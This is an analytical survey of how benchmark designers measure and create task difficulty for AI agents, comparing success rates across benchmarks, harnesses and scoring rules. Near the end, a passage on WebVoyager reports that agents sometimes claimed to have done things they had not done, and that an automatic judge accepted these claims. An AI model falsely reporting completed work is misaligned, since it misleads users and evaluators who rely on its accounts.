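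The score also partly measures the wrong thing, because it rates the complexity of a query that the agent never writes. The agent clicks through screens instead. A fact from a single table may be six menus deep, and the result of a complicated query may already appear on a page the business uses every day. In their own analysis, Mo and colleagues found that navigating the interface was the main challenge and that 74.5% of actions were clicks. The scheme also rates changing data as harder than reading it, but this factor cannot distinguish the evaluated tasks because they all only retrieve information.

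### How TASTE generates harder tasks

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve customers by calling tools, such as a flight search or a refund function, and divides difficulty into two kinds. Structural difficulty comes from the sequence of tool calls that solves the task. It grows as the sequence gets longer and as a larger share of the calls change data. Interaction difficulty comes from everything around that sequence, including vague requests, misleading records and uncooperative customers.

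Benchmark writers usually invent a story first and then work out which tools it needs. As a result they tend to repeat themselves, and the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench use only 30 different tool sequences. TASTE, the team's generator, starts from the sequences. It builds each one a tool at a time and chooses the next tool from the previous two, with a probability that rises with the ratio

S⁺ / S⁻

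S⁺ reflects how often the tool followed those two in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and S⁻ reflects how often it did so in sequences judged implausible. The ratio makes nonsensical sequences unlikely, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. Training raised the share of plausible sequences to 86.7%, from 6.7% when tools were picked at random. The generator then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and takes one representative from each group.

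A language model writes a customer request and database records to match each sequence of tool calls. Another agent then checks that the task can be solved by attempting it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details hidden. The team tested this check on existing tasks known to be valid or faulty. All the airline tasks that passed were valid, as were 97% of the retail tasks that passed, but the check also rejected about a fifth of the valid tasks. The evidence is limited because only 17 of the test tasks were faulty.

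The last stage makes the interaction harder without changing the solution. In one basic airline task, a customer gives both reservation numbers, asks to move a delayed flight from San Francisco to JFK, and later requests the $50 compensation. In the harder version, the customer tells the agent to look up the reservations and has a second, similar booking to Newark. The customer also insists on paying with a card that is not on file and demands $150. Both versions require the same sequence of ten tool calls.

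The table shows success rates on the old and new airline tasks. Two different models played the customer.

| Agent | Old tasks, Gemini-3-Flash as customer | New tasks, same customer | Old tasks, GPT-5.2 as customer | New tasks, same customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 58% | 34% |
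| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% | 41% | 48% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash tied on the old tasks, but the new ones separate them by 30 points, about three standard errors with 50 tasks. The order of the other agents is less stable. GPT-5.2 beats Gemini-3-Flash by 15 points with one simulated customer and loses by 22 with the other, so some of the added difficulty depends on which simulated customer is used.

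Much of the drop may come from longer solutions alone. The average airline solution grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4, so an agent that gets each call right 95% of the time would fall from about 86% success to 56% even if no call were harder. But adversarial rewriting also makes tasks harder by itself, since success rates fell by 36 to 55% relative to the basic versions when Gemini 3 rewrote tasks without changing their tool sequences.

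Lower scores did not always separate the agents better. Keren and colleagues also applied TASTE to AppWorld, where agents write code that operates everyday apps. Four agents scored between 84% and 86% on 50 basic tasks and between 50% and 60% on the hardened versions. The largest gap on the hardened tasks is about one standard error, so the four agents are still tied.

### Useful and artificial difficulty

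The easiest way to lower scores is to write a bad task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) lists common mistakes, based on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. Some task writers leave out information that only they have, such as which misspellings in a set of invoices count as the same supplier. Others add so many formatting rules that an agent does the work but fails because it put a dollar sign in front of a number, a problem Bercovich calls clerical difficulty.

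Limits on time, memory or permissions cause similar trouble. A task with barely enough memory can succeed on one computer and fail on a nearly identical one. Short time limits hide whether an agent was close to a solution or nowhere near one, and warning agents about the time left made them behave irrationally. Bercovich thinks repetition is no better as a way to add difficulty, because extracting text from a hundred images tests much the same ability as extracting it from ten.

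Bercovich's example of real difficulty is installing Windows XP in a virtual machine. The instructions are a few short paragraphs. The agent has to realize that nobody will be there to click through the installer, and build a custom disc that answers every question in advance. If it misses one, the installer stops at a dialog box and the task fails. The agent must also judge from the growth of the virtual disk when the installation has finished, then restart the machine without the disc. The official benchmark does not include this task because it took too long to run.

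Artificial difficulty makes a test look harder while making it worse at telling models apart. Suppose two agents complete 90% and 80% of a set of sound tasks, and an unstated formatting rule then makes 30% of their successful runs fail at random. Their scores fall to 63% and 56%, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to seven. In item response theory, the rule has lowered the upper limit d, so even the most capable agent could succeed at most 70% of the time.

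Pop-ups, difficult customers and long tasks are harder to classify. They belong in a benchmark if they are part of the work the score is supposed to represent and a more able agent can overcome them. Repetition can meet both conditions, despite Bercovich's objection, because an agent that processes invoices has to get the hundredth one right. But a benchmark that gets most of its difficulty from length measures reliability more than the ability to solve new problems, and its designers should disclose that.

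Bercovich's advice comes from experience rather than an experiment. Bercovich recommends checking a task by running several capable agents on it, about five times each, and reading the failed attempts. If the agents fail because the instructions were insufficient or the tests too strict, the author should fix the task.

### Whether design labels predict failures

WebForge's levels predict average success well. The table gives the results of the six best models that could see screenshots.

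| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.4% | 73.5% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82.4% | 68.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% |

The six models' scores span 6.3 points at Level 1, about two standard errors. At Level 3, which has nearly the same number of tasks, they span 29.3 points, more than seven standard errors. The tasks that the designers labeled as harder therefore separate these models better, although today's best agents are much stronger and telling them apart may require harder tasks still.

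The labels are less useful for explaining why agents fail. Success falls from easy to hard on each of the seven dimensions, but the dimensions tend to rise together, partly because the combination rules require it. The rank correlation between page transitions and reasoning is 0.75, so lower success on long tasks could be due to the reasoning they require. The evidence for visual difficulty is better because Yuan and colleagues tested it directly by removing the screenshots. Without them, Gemini-3-Pro lost 6 points at Level 1 and 23 at Level 3. The labels can also be wrong for individual tasks. Fifteen of the 301 Level 1 tasks were not solved by any model, so they are either much harder than their label indicates or faulty.

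ComponentBench shows a similar pattern. Guan and colleagues labelled tasks before building them, and average success fell from 87.3% in the easiest tier to 65.2% in the hardest. The best single predictor of failure was how precisely the agent had to point or drag. Its correlation with the failure rate was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between tasks. The label for controls hidden in layers of menus had a correlation of 0.41 for screenshot-only agents but almost none (0.05) for agents with direct access to the page's code.

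Results on whether longer tasks are harder are mixed. On TASTE's tasks, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower when the solution was long than when it was short, and 16 to 31 points lower on airline and retail tasks with a large share of data-changing calls. Mo and colleagues concluded that length does not directly track difficulty in EntWorld. They report that the agent they trained succeeded on 17.4% of short tasks, 16.0% of medium ones and 23.5% of long ones. But these figures add up to the agent's overall success rate of 56.9%, and the figures for two other agents also add up to their overall rates. The figures are therefore probably percentages of all tasks, and we would need the number of tasks of each length to tell whether long tasks are harder.

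Designers go wrong most clearly when they judge a task's difficulty by their own effort. Guan and colleagues found nine types of control that people operate in one or two steps but that agents managed less than 60% of the time. Agents successfully resized a table column in only 24.4% of attempts. They usually found the right slider or divider but could not judge how far to drag it. Conversely, Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, while a person would need days.

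## Measuring difficulty from agents' own results

Designers can run several agents and see which tasks they fail, instead of judging in advance what agents will find hard. This corrects some wrong guesses, but the result depends on which agents the designers choose, how many attempts each agent gets and how the designers turn the results into difficulty labels.

### Three definitions of "hard"

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, built a simulated phone with 28 apps and ran eight reference models on 256 test tasks. They sorted the tasks by the models' average success rate and average progress rate, which is the share of a task's subgoals that an agent reaches. Tasks with at least 75% on both are at Level 1. Of the others, those with at least 25% success and 50% progress are at Level 2, and those with any success and at least 25% progress are at Level 3. The rest are at Level 4.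 Levels 1 to 4 have 20, 73, 83 and 80 tasks.

*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns difficulty levels by rank instead of by threshold. The benchmark has 60 tasks each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and "cross-office" work that combines several file types. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, in three harnesses and averaged its scores on each task, which include partial credit. Within each group of 60, the 20% of tasks with the highest average scores are Easy, the next 30% Medium, the next 30% Hard and the lowest 20% Expert.

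Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, gave 381 WebArena tasks to five models, with five attempts per model. They labeled a task Easy if all 25 attempts succeeded, Hard if all 25 failed, and Medium otherwise. There were 14 Easy tasks, 209 Medium and 158 Hard.

| | MobileGym | EvoCowork | WebArena study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used | Eight models | One model in three harnesses | Five models in one harness |
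| Hardest level | Too little success or progress for Level 3 | Lowest-scoring 20% of each group | No success in 25 attempts |
| Share of tasks in it | 31% | 20% | 41% |

A task that agents complete in only one of 25 attempts is Medium under the WebArena rule, and so is a task they complete in 24 of 25. In MobileGym, a 4% success rate would put the first task at Level 3 or 4, depending on how far the failed attempts got. In EvoCowork, its label would depend on the other 59 tasks in its group.

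EvoCowork's difficulty labels therefore mean different things in different groups. Running in the Claude Code harness, Sonnet 5 scored 18.6 out of 100 on Medium cross-office tasks and 18.0 on Hard presentations. Fixed quotas can also force a distinction that the results don't support. All 12 Expert document tasks and some of the Hard ones scored zero, so the team broke the tie by the structure of the work and then by task number. Another model, GLM 5.3, later run in the OpenHands harness, scored higher on the Expert documents (21.3) than on the Hard ones (10.4).

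Thresholds avoid that problem, but the number of tasks at each level then depends on the reference models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the sorting with only four of their eight models, the counts changed to 25, 99, 58 and 74.

The all-or-nothing rule is sensitive to the number of attempts. With one attempt per model, Zambrano and colleagues would have labelled 188 tasks Hard and 38 Easy. After five attempts per model, 158 tasks were Hard and 14 were Easy, and the number of Hard tasks was still falling. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, all 25 attempts will fail 28% of the time. Some of the Hard tasks may not be difficult, because WebArena's checkers sometimes reject correct answers.

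The same team then tried the 158 Hard tasks with agents that wrote a plan first, and these agents completed 45 of the tasks at least once. The paper credits planning for all 45, but each task got 195 new attempts across all combinations of models and plan formats, compared with 25 attempts before. Even if planning made no difference, a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 78% chance of failing the first 25 attempts and an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 195. The best single combination completed about 17 of the 158 tasks, with five attempts at each.

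### Removing the tasks that models solve

Some designers discard the tasks that current models complete, as MMLU-Pro and BrowseComp did. This makes a benchmark harder quickly, but it is unfair to the models used as the filter.

Suppose agents A and B are equally able and a designer has 300 candidate tasks. Both agents always complete 100 of them. On another 100, each agent succeeds in a random half of its attempts. The agents have different strengths on the last 100, so A always completes 50 of them and never completes the other 50, while B does the reverse. Each agent completes about 200 of the 300 tasks, or 67%.

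The designer runs A once and removes every task it completes. About 100 tasks remain. A failed 50 of these by bad luck. It cannot do the other 50, but B can. When both agents take the finished test, A completes about 25 tasks and B about 75. The filter has created a 50-point gap between equally able agents. If the designer publishes A's filtering run as its score, A gets 0%.

If B came out a year after A, the bias would also make B's 75% look like major progress. Filtering with both agents removes the unfairness between them but puts both at a disadvantage against newer models with different strengths. MMLU-Pro's filter was milder because it removed only questions that most of the eight models got right, so whether a question stayed did not depend on a single model's luck or weakness.

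Sorting tasks by difficulty creates the same bias within the hardest level, and both EvoCowork and MobileGym show signs of it. On Expert tasks, Sonnet 5 scored between 2.3 and 3.8 in the three harnesses that Liu and colleagues used to set their levels, but 8.5 in a fourth harness, mini-SWE-agent. On Easy tasks, it scored between 80.6 and 84.8 in the first three and 80.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Its overall score in mini-SWE-agent was 38.1, only slightly above the best of the other three (36.7). Selection would produce this pattern, although mini-SWE-agent may simply suit the hardest tasks better.

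The evidence from MobileGym is more direct because the runs stayed the same and only the labels changed. When all eight models set the levels, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro completed 6.2% of Level 4 tasks and Qwen3.6-Plus completed 3.8%. When only four models set them, including Doubao but not Qwen, Doubao's Level 4 score fell to zero and Qwen's rose to 8.1%, reversing their order. These percentages represent only a handful of tasks, but all four models that still set the levels scored lower on the new Level 4, and three of the four excluded models scored higher.

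For a fairer check of the labels, Wu and colleagues tested a small model that took no part in the sorting, Qwen3-VL-4B. It completed 71.2%, 12.3%, 0.6% and 0.3% of the tasks at the four levels, so the order of the levels holds for a new model, even if the exact scores at the top level favour models outside the panel.

### Tests that start near the floor

If a benchmark is hard enough, nearly every agent fails nearly every task when the benchmark is released. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) has 302 web research tasks, which took people an average of 272.5 steps each, such as clicks and typing. The VeriGUI Team tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses, and Google's Deep Research agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10.3%. GPT-5 with a simple search tool scored 9.9%, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent with o3 scored 8.6%.

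The standard error of the top score is 1.7 points, so the test cannot separate those three, but it can separate them from the weakest agents. Qwen-VL-Max, which used a browser, completed 0.7% of the tasks, more than five standard errors below the leader. A test with scores near zero can therefore still identify agents that have started to succeed, but it cannot rank the rest.

Partial credit recovers some of the missing information. VeriWeb also reports a completion rate, the share of the required items that an agent's answer gets right. Four agents with success rates between 6.6% and 6.9% had completion rates from 23.3% to 31.2%. The team also used average completion rates to sort the tasks that no agent completed into four levels: above 15%, from 5% to 15%, below 5%, and exactly zero. Most of the benchmark's tasks fall into these levels.

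These finer figures depend on the language model o3, which judges the answers. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with human scores on a sample of 50 answers, but it was stricter than people on answers of middling quality, where partial credit matters most.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has scores even closer to zero. It contains more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of professional work, developed with over 250 industry experts. On the hardest level, common combinations of model and harness fully completed less than 1% of the tasks on average. At such low rates, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. If one agent has twice the odds of success of another, and their success rates are 1% and 0.5%, it takes about 2,400 tasks for the difference to equal two standard errors. With the same odds ratio but rates of 67% and 50%, it takes about 70.

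Most agents score near zero on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, but the best score much higher. The average pass rate across 17 models was 6.4%, while Grok 4.5 reached 28.3%. The benchmark also gives partial credit for intermediate steps, so it can still show differences between models that complete almost no tasks.

Low launch scores can go out of date quickly, as they did on BrowseComp and ARC-AGI-3. VeriWeb's 10.3% comes from 2025 agents, so it is poor evidence of what current agents can do. Agents' Last Exam keeps gaining tasks, so its scores from different dates will show progress only if they cover the same tasks.

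### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Measuring difficulty from agents' own results is expensive. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, an average run costs $10.80 and takes 89 minutes, so ten attempts at one task would cost $108 and take nearly 15 hours of running time. Two studies tried to predict difficulty from the task itself.

*Agent psychometrics* covers four coding benchmarks. It first fits a Rasch model to existing results to get a difficulty for each task. It then describes each task in two ways, with an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text) and with 15 ratings by a language model, for example of how much specialist knowledge the task requires. Finally, it trains a linear formula to predict the fitted difficulties from these descriptions.

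The authors tested the formula on tasks, and then on whole benchmarks, that were not used to fit it. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the table, the "no task information" column uses only the average success rate of each agent or model, and the last column uses difficulties fitted to the actual results. GSO is a benchmark in which agents make software run faster.

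| Tested on | No task information | Predicted difficulty | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new tasks | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, new tasks | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO, new tasks | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, new tasks | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, whole benchmark new | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| GSO, whole benchmark new | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

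The predictions help in every case, but on most benchmarks they close less than half of the gap to the fitted difficulties. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement gave an AUC of 0.79, and adding the code, the tests and the correct solution raised it to 0.85. A task's designer has all of these, so the method suits benchmark builders better than outsiders who can see only the question.

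Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, argue that AUC makes such predictions look better than they are. A formula that accounts for which agents are strong gets a higher AUC, even if it uses no information about the tasks. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.72, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.81. *Agent psychometrics* partly guards against this with its "no task information" column, so the improvement over that column is a better guide than the AUC itself.

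Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predictions rank the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. They used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, covering areas such as web navigation, computer security and office work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task without attempting it in the real environment. Smaller open models then tried to predict each next word or part of a word in this text. High uncertainty in their predictions might be a sign of a hard task. The full version combined five models' uncertainty measures with embeddings and simple facts about the task and benchmark.

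The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the formula had been fitted to data that included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it had not. Predictions based only on the length of the task description had a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. In a separate comparison using the same kind of formula, the predictions correctly identified the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% by chance. The method used about 4% of the tokens needed for ten runs per task. The predictions may be accurate enough to choose which candidate tasks to test first, but not to label individual tasks.

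The errors might also be useful, because a task that agents find much harder than predicted may be broken, and if they find one much easier, they may have seen the answer during training. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already identified. One lacked necessary information and turned out harder than predicted, and the other showed signs of contamination and turned out easier. The formula had predicted the same difficulty for both, close to the benchmark's average. The success rates alone, 9% and 72%, show that the first was unusually hard and the second fairly easy, so these examples do not show that the prediction added anything.

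### The same tasks in a different harness

Difficulty also depends on the harness, though all of these measurements treat it as a property of the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks in four harnesses, with four attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for two of the models on 45 software repairs from SWE-bench and on LOCA-Bench's 75 long planning tasks.

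| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash, repairs | MiniMax M3, repairs | DeepSeek V4 Flash, planning | MiniMax M3, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31% | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| OpenCode | 32% | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Pi CLI | 36% | 52% | 29% | 13% |
| Codex CLI | 36% | 31% | 51% | 87% |

When MiniMax runs in OpenCode, the planning tasks are much harder for it than the repairs, but in Codex CLI they are much easier. A designer who ranked these tasks by MiniMax's results would get opposite orders in the two harnesses. The harness also affects which model scores higher on the planning tasks. DeepSeek leads by 16 points in Pi CLI, while MiniMax leads by 36 points in Codex CLI.

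This is a problem for *Agent psychometrics*, which calculates an agent's ability by adding a number for the model to a number for the harness. Under that rule, a model that is better than another in one harness must be better in all of them. The rule still predicted results well for new pairings of known models and harnesses, with an AUC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 from each task's average success rate. The rule may work for typical pairings but miss exceptional ones, and *Agent psychometrics* warns that it could fail as developers train more models for specific harnesses.

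Some of these differences have little to do with the work itself. On EvoCowork, GLM 5.3 scored 42.3 in Claude Code but 22.2 in OpenHands. It failed to deliver a required file on 12% of tasks in Claude Code and on 56% in OpenHands. Sonnet 5 scored 33.9 in Claude Code and 36.7 in OpenHands, so which model scores higher depends on the harness. On VeriWeb, GPT-5 completed 9.9% of the tasks with a search tool and 3.0% with a full browser, although the browser gave it more ways to act.

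### Limits on time, steps and tokens

A time limit can make a slow agent fail a task it could otherwise solve. If two agents both solve a task reliably, one in 40 minutes and the other in 70, a one-hour limit makes the task easy for the first and impossible for the second. This matters on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, where agents often ran out of time after completing part of a task. A longer limit would probably raise some scores, but it would not prevent every failure, because some agents stopped early when they had not checked their work properly.

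MobileGym's designers tried to keep the step limit from affecting the results by giving each task 15, 30, 45 or 60 steps, comfortably more than the shortest solution needs, and 15 more if the agent also had to fill in an answer form. Extra steps do not help an agent that is stuck. In a test on a real phone, the held-out Qwen model was trying to publish a forum post and kept pressing a disabled "Post" button until its 60 steps ran out. After training on MobileGym, it identified the missing required tag and finished in 22 steps. On WebArena, an agent that Zambrano and colleagues told to cut a price by 10% did not save the change and kept cutting the price until its 30 steps ran out.

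Token budgets have similarly uneven effects. Zhang and colleagues tested several pairings, and in one of them, Qwen3.6 in Pi CLI on the software repairs, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of all the tokens. Nearly all of the pairing's tokens went to failed attempts, so a cap would probably have saved a lot of money and prevented few successes. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where an average run uses 9.8 million tokens, a cap of one million would stop many agents before they could finish, making the tasks look harder than they are.

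## The same agents on easier and harder web benchmarks

If two agents tie because a test is too easy for them, a harder test should separate them. Three pairs of benchmarks let us check this, because some agents have scores on both the older test and its harder successor. WebChoreArena follows WebArena, and Online-Mind2Web follows WebVoyager. OSWorld 2.0 follows OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on a whole desktop computer, including its browser.

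### Checking whether only the difficulty changed

A gap between two agents can also widen because the harder tasks need a skill that only one of them has. A short calculation helps to distinguish the two cases. If every task on a test has the same difficulty b, the Rasch model implies that the score s of an agent with ability θ satisfies

ln(s / (1−s)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of success. Subtracting one agent's log-odds from another's removes b and leaves the difference in ability. If only the difficulty changes, every agent's log-odds should therefore shift by the same amount, so the gap between two agents should stay roughly constant in log-odds but change in points. For example, scores of 95% and 90% are 5 points apart, or 0.75 in log-odds. On a harder test where the second agent scores 50%, the first should score 68%.

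Guan and colleagues added 912 newly written hard tasks, called Core, to the original 2,910 in ComponentBench, the set of brief interactions with page elements. They ran two models on both sets in the same two harnesses, which makes the comparison fairly clean. Browser Use gives the model access to the page's code, and the other harness gives it only screenshots.

| Harness | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
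|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Original | 95.2% | 85.8% | 9.4 | 1.19 |
| Browser Use | Core | 84.5% | 57.8% | 26.7 | 1.38 |
| Screenshots only | Original | 85.4% | 77.1% | 8.3 | 0.55 |
| Screenshots only | Core | 60.9% | 37.7% | 23.2 | 0.95 |

In Browser Use, the gap in points nearly triples, but the log-odds gap changes by only 0.19, which chance could easily explain, so difficulty alone is enough to explain the result. With screenshots only, the log-odds gap grows by 0.39, more than three standard errors, so something else probably changed too. Pointing and dragging precisely may be partly a separate skill. Guan's team also built Core around the interactions that still separated current agents, and that choice alone would widen the gaps.

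A larger log-odds gap on the harder test generally suggests that it measures a skill on which the agents differ more, or that its tasks have higher discrimination. A smaller gap suggests that the leader's advantage on the easier test came from something that does not help on the harder one, such as memorized answers.

Small changes in the log-odds gap mean little in this check, because mixed task difficulties and broken tasks can also shrink the gap. Suppose two agents are one unit of ability apart. If every task matches the weaker agent's ability, they score 50% and 73%, and the log-odds gap is 1. If half the tasks are three units easier than that and half are three units harder, they score 50% and 55%, and the gap is only 0.2. Broken tasks have a similar effect near the ceiling. If nobody can pass a fifth of the benchmark, agents that complete 95% and 90% of the sound tasks score 76% and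 72% overall, and their log-odds gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.21.

### WebArena and WebChoreArena

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 532 tasks on four of the sites in WebArena, which has 812 tasks. The new tasks are tedious chores that require an agent to remember many facts, calculate with them or carry information from one page to another. One task is to add up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. The team tested early task ideas on a Claude-based agent to find its weaknesses. Eight students attempted one task from each template and completed 50.2%, compared with 78% for people on WebArena. The students failed mostly because they miscounted or overlooked an instruction.

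*WebDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both benchmarks for several harnesses running GPT-4o. These results are now out of date. The last row of the table, from January 2026, shows the results for a GPT-5 agent tested in *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Harness | Model | WebArena | WebChoreArena | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 1.8% | 3.5 |
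| AWM | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 5.4% | 2.4 |
| AgentOccam | GPT-4o | 46.6% | 8.0% | 2.3 |
| WebDART | GPT-4o | 48.1% | 15.2% | 1.6 |
| ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | 47.4% | 1.0 |

SteP and AWM were roughly tied on WebArena, as were AgentOccam and WebDART. On WebChoreArena, AWM completed three times as many tasks as SteP, and WebDART completed nearly twice as many as AgentOccam. The gap between WebDART and AgentOccam grew from 1.5 points on WebArena to 7.2 on WebChoreArena, or from 0.06 to 0.72 in log-odds. The WebChoreArena gap is more than three standard errors, so the harder test separates the two agents. But if only the difficulty had changed, the falls in the last column would be about equal, and they range from 1.0 to 3.5.

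WebDART's design suggests why. It splits a task into finding the pages, extracting the data and analysing it, and it can write a program to do the counting or sorting. On WebArena, Yang's team turned off this splitting and used only the part that finds pages. The two WebDART scores therefore come from different versions of the agent, and only the version used for chores had the tools to handle a lot of data. The other harnesses' WebArena scores come from earlier papers, so differences in settings may also contribute.

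Miyai's team recorded whether agents reached the page they needed, which gives better evidence that the chores test a different skill. In the BrowserGym harness, the models differed much less in reaching that page than in using the information they found there. GPT-4o reached it on 56% to 81% of tasks, depending on the site, but completed only 2% to 6%. GPT-5 reached it on 73% to 83% and completed 44% to 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it at least as often as GPT-5 on every site but completed fewer tasks.

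The same team reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on WebArena in BrowserGym. On WebChoreArena they scored 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3%. Faults in WebArena probably contributed to the similar scores. The team reviewed 229 tasks that three BrowserGym agents had all failed and found faulty answers, instructions or checks in about 134, which is 20% of the tasks outside the map site. By this estimate, WebArena scores would level off at around 80%. WebChoreArena specifies the format of each answer to try to avoid such faults, so its lower scores are unlikely to come from a worse checker.

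Settings can change these scores as much as a new model does. With GPT-5, Miyai and colleagues measured 48.3% for BrowserGym and 45.1% for AgentOccam, while Yang and colleagues measured 21.2% and 21.6%. The effort setting may be one cause. On a sample of 102 tasks, reducing GPT-5's effort from the default to low cut its success on calculation tasks from 52.2% to 17.4%. Wang and colleagues compared ColorBrowserAgent's 47.4% with the 21.2% figure for BrowserGym, which gave their agent a 26-point lead. When Miyai's team ran both agents, they scored about the same, with 47.9% for ColorBrowserAgent and 48.3% for BrowserGym.

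The newest results in the WebArena family avoid many of these problems. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks on 20 new self-hosted applications. In 204 tasks the agent works on one site, and in the other 96 it has to coordinate two or more, for instance to summarize a support ticket in a notes application. Each agent attempted both kinds with the same settings and scoring system, so the multi-site tasks can serve as the harder test.

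| Harness | Model | One site | Several sites | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.63 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 0.44 |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 49.0% | 0.71 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 59.8% | 46.9% | 0.52 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.5% | 0.63 |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 18.8% | 0.88 |
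| GenericAgent | Gemma4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 1.38 |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.8% | 9.4% | 1.55 |

The five agents in coding harnesses (the first five rows) fall by similar amounts, as expected if tasks on several sites are simply harder. GPT 6.1 Sol leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.60 in log-odds on one kind of task and 0.59 on the other. Its lead in points also barely changes, because both agents are near the middle of the scale, where a shift in difficulty affects their scores about equally. Agents in GenericAgent, a simpler harness that asks the model for its reasoning and an action at each step, mostly fall further. Working across sites seems to depend on the harness as well as the model, though with 96 tasks the evidence from any single pair of agents is weak.

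GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 62.3% on the whole benchmark. On the 96 harder tasks, Opus leads by 3.1 points, less than half a standard error. Each agent completes about half of the harder tasks, so the tie cannot be due to easy tasks, but 96 tasks may be too few to tell the two agents apart.

### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of the tasks were too easy. They wrote a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

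Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. An annotator needed up to 5 steps for each of the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones. The team started agents on the relevant website, told them not to use Google Search, and had at least two people judge every run. The table gives the results for 2025, which are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

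| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search agent | 51% | 22% |
| Browser Use | Close to 90% | 30.0% |
| Operator | Close to 90% | 61.3% |

Two agents that tied near the maximum score on the easier benchmark were 31 points apart on the harder one. Three other agents scored between 28% and 31% on the harder benchmark, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, so it clearly separated two strong agents from four weaker ones.

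People judged the search agent's results on both benchmarks, so its scores give a rough estimate of how much of this was due to difficulty. Its log-odds of success fell by 1.3. With the same fall, an agent that really completed 90% of WebVoyager would score about 71% on Online-Mind2Web. Operator's 61.3% is fairly close to that, given that the estimate rests on two samples of 100 tasks, but Browser Use's 30.0% is far below it. The estimate may also overstate the change in difficulty for other agents, because the search agent depends entirely on shortcuts that the new tasks were less likely to offer.

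A lenient judge probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. Browser Use's WebVoyager score came from an automatic judge, a language model that read the agent's final answer and screenshots. Agents sometimes claimed to have done things they had not done, and the judge accepted these claims. On Online-Mind2Web, the same type of judge disagreed with human reviewers on 28.7% of Browser Use's runs. Even if every disagreement were a failed run that the judge passed, the agent's score would have risen only from 30.0% to 58.7%, so judging errors of this size could not have produced a score near 90% on these tasks. The WebVoyager tasks must also have been easier for Browser Use, or its settings there more favourable.

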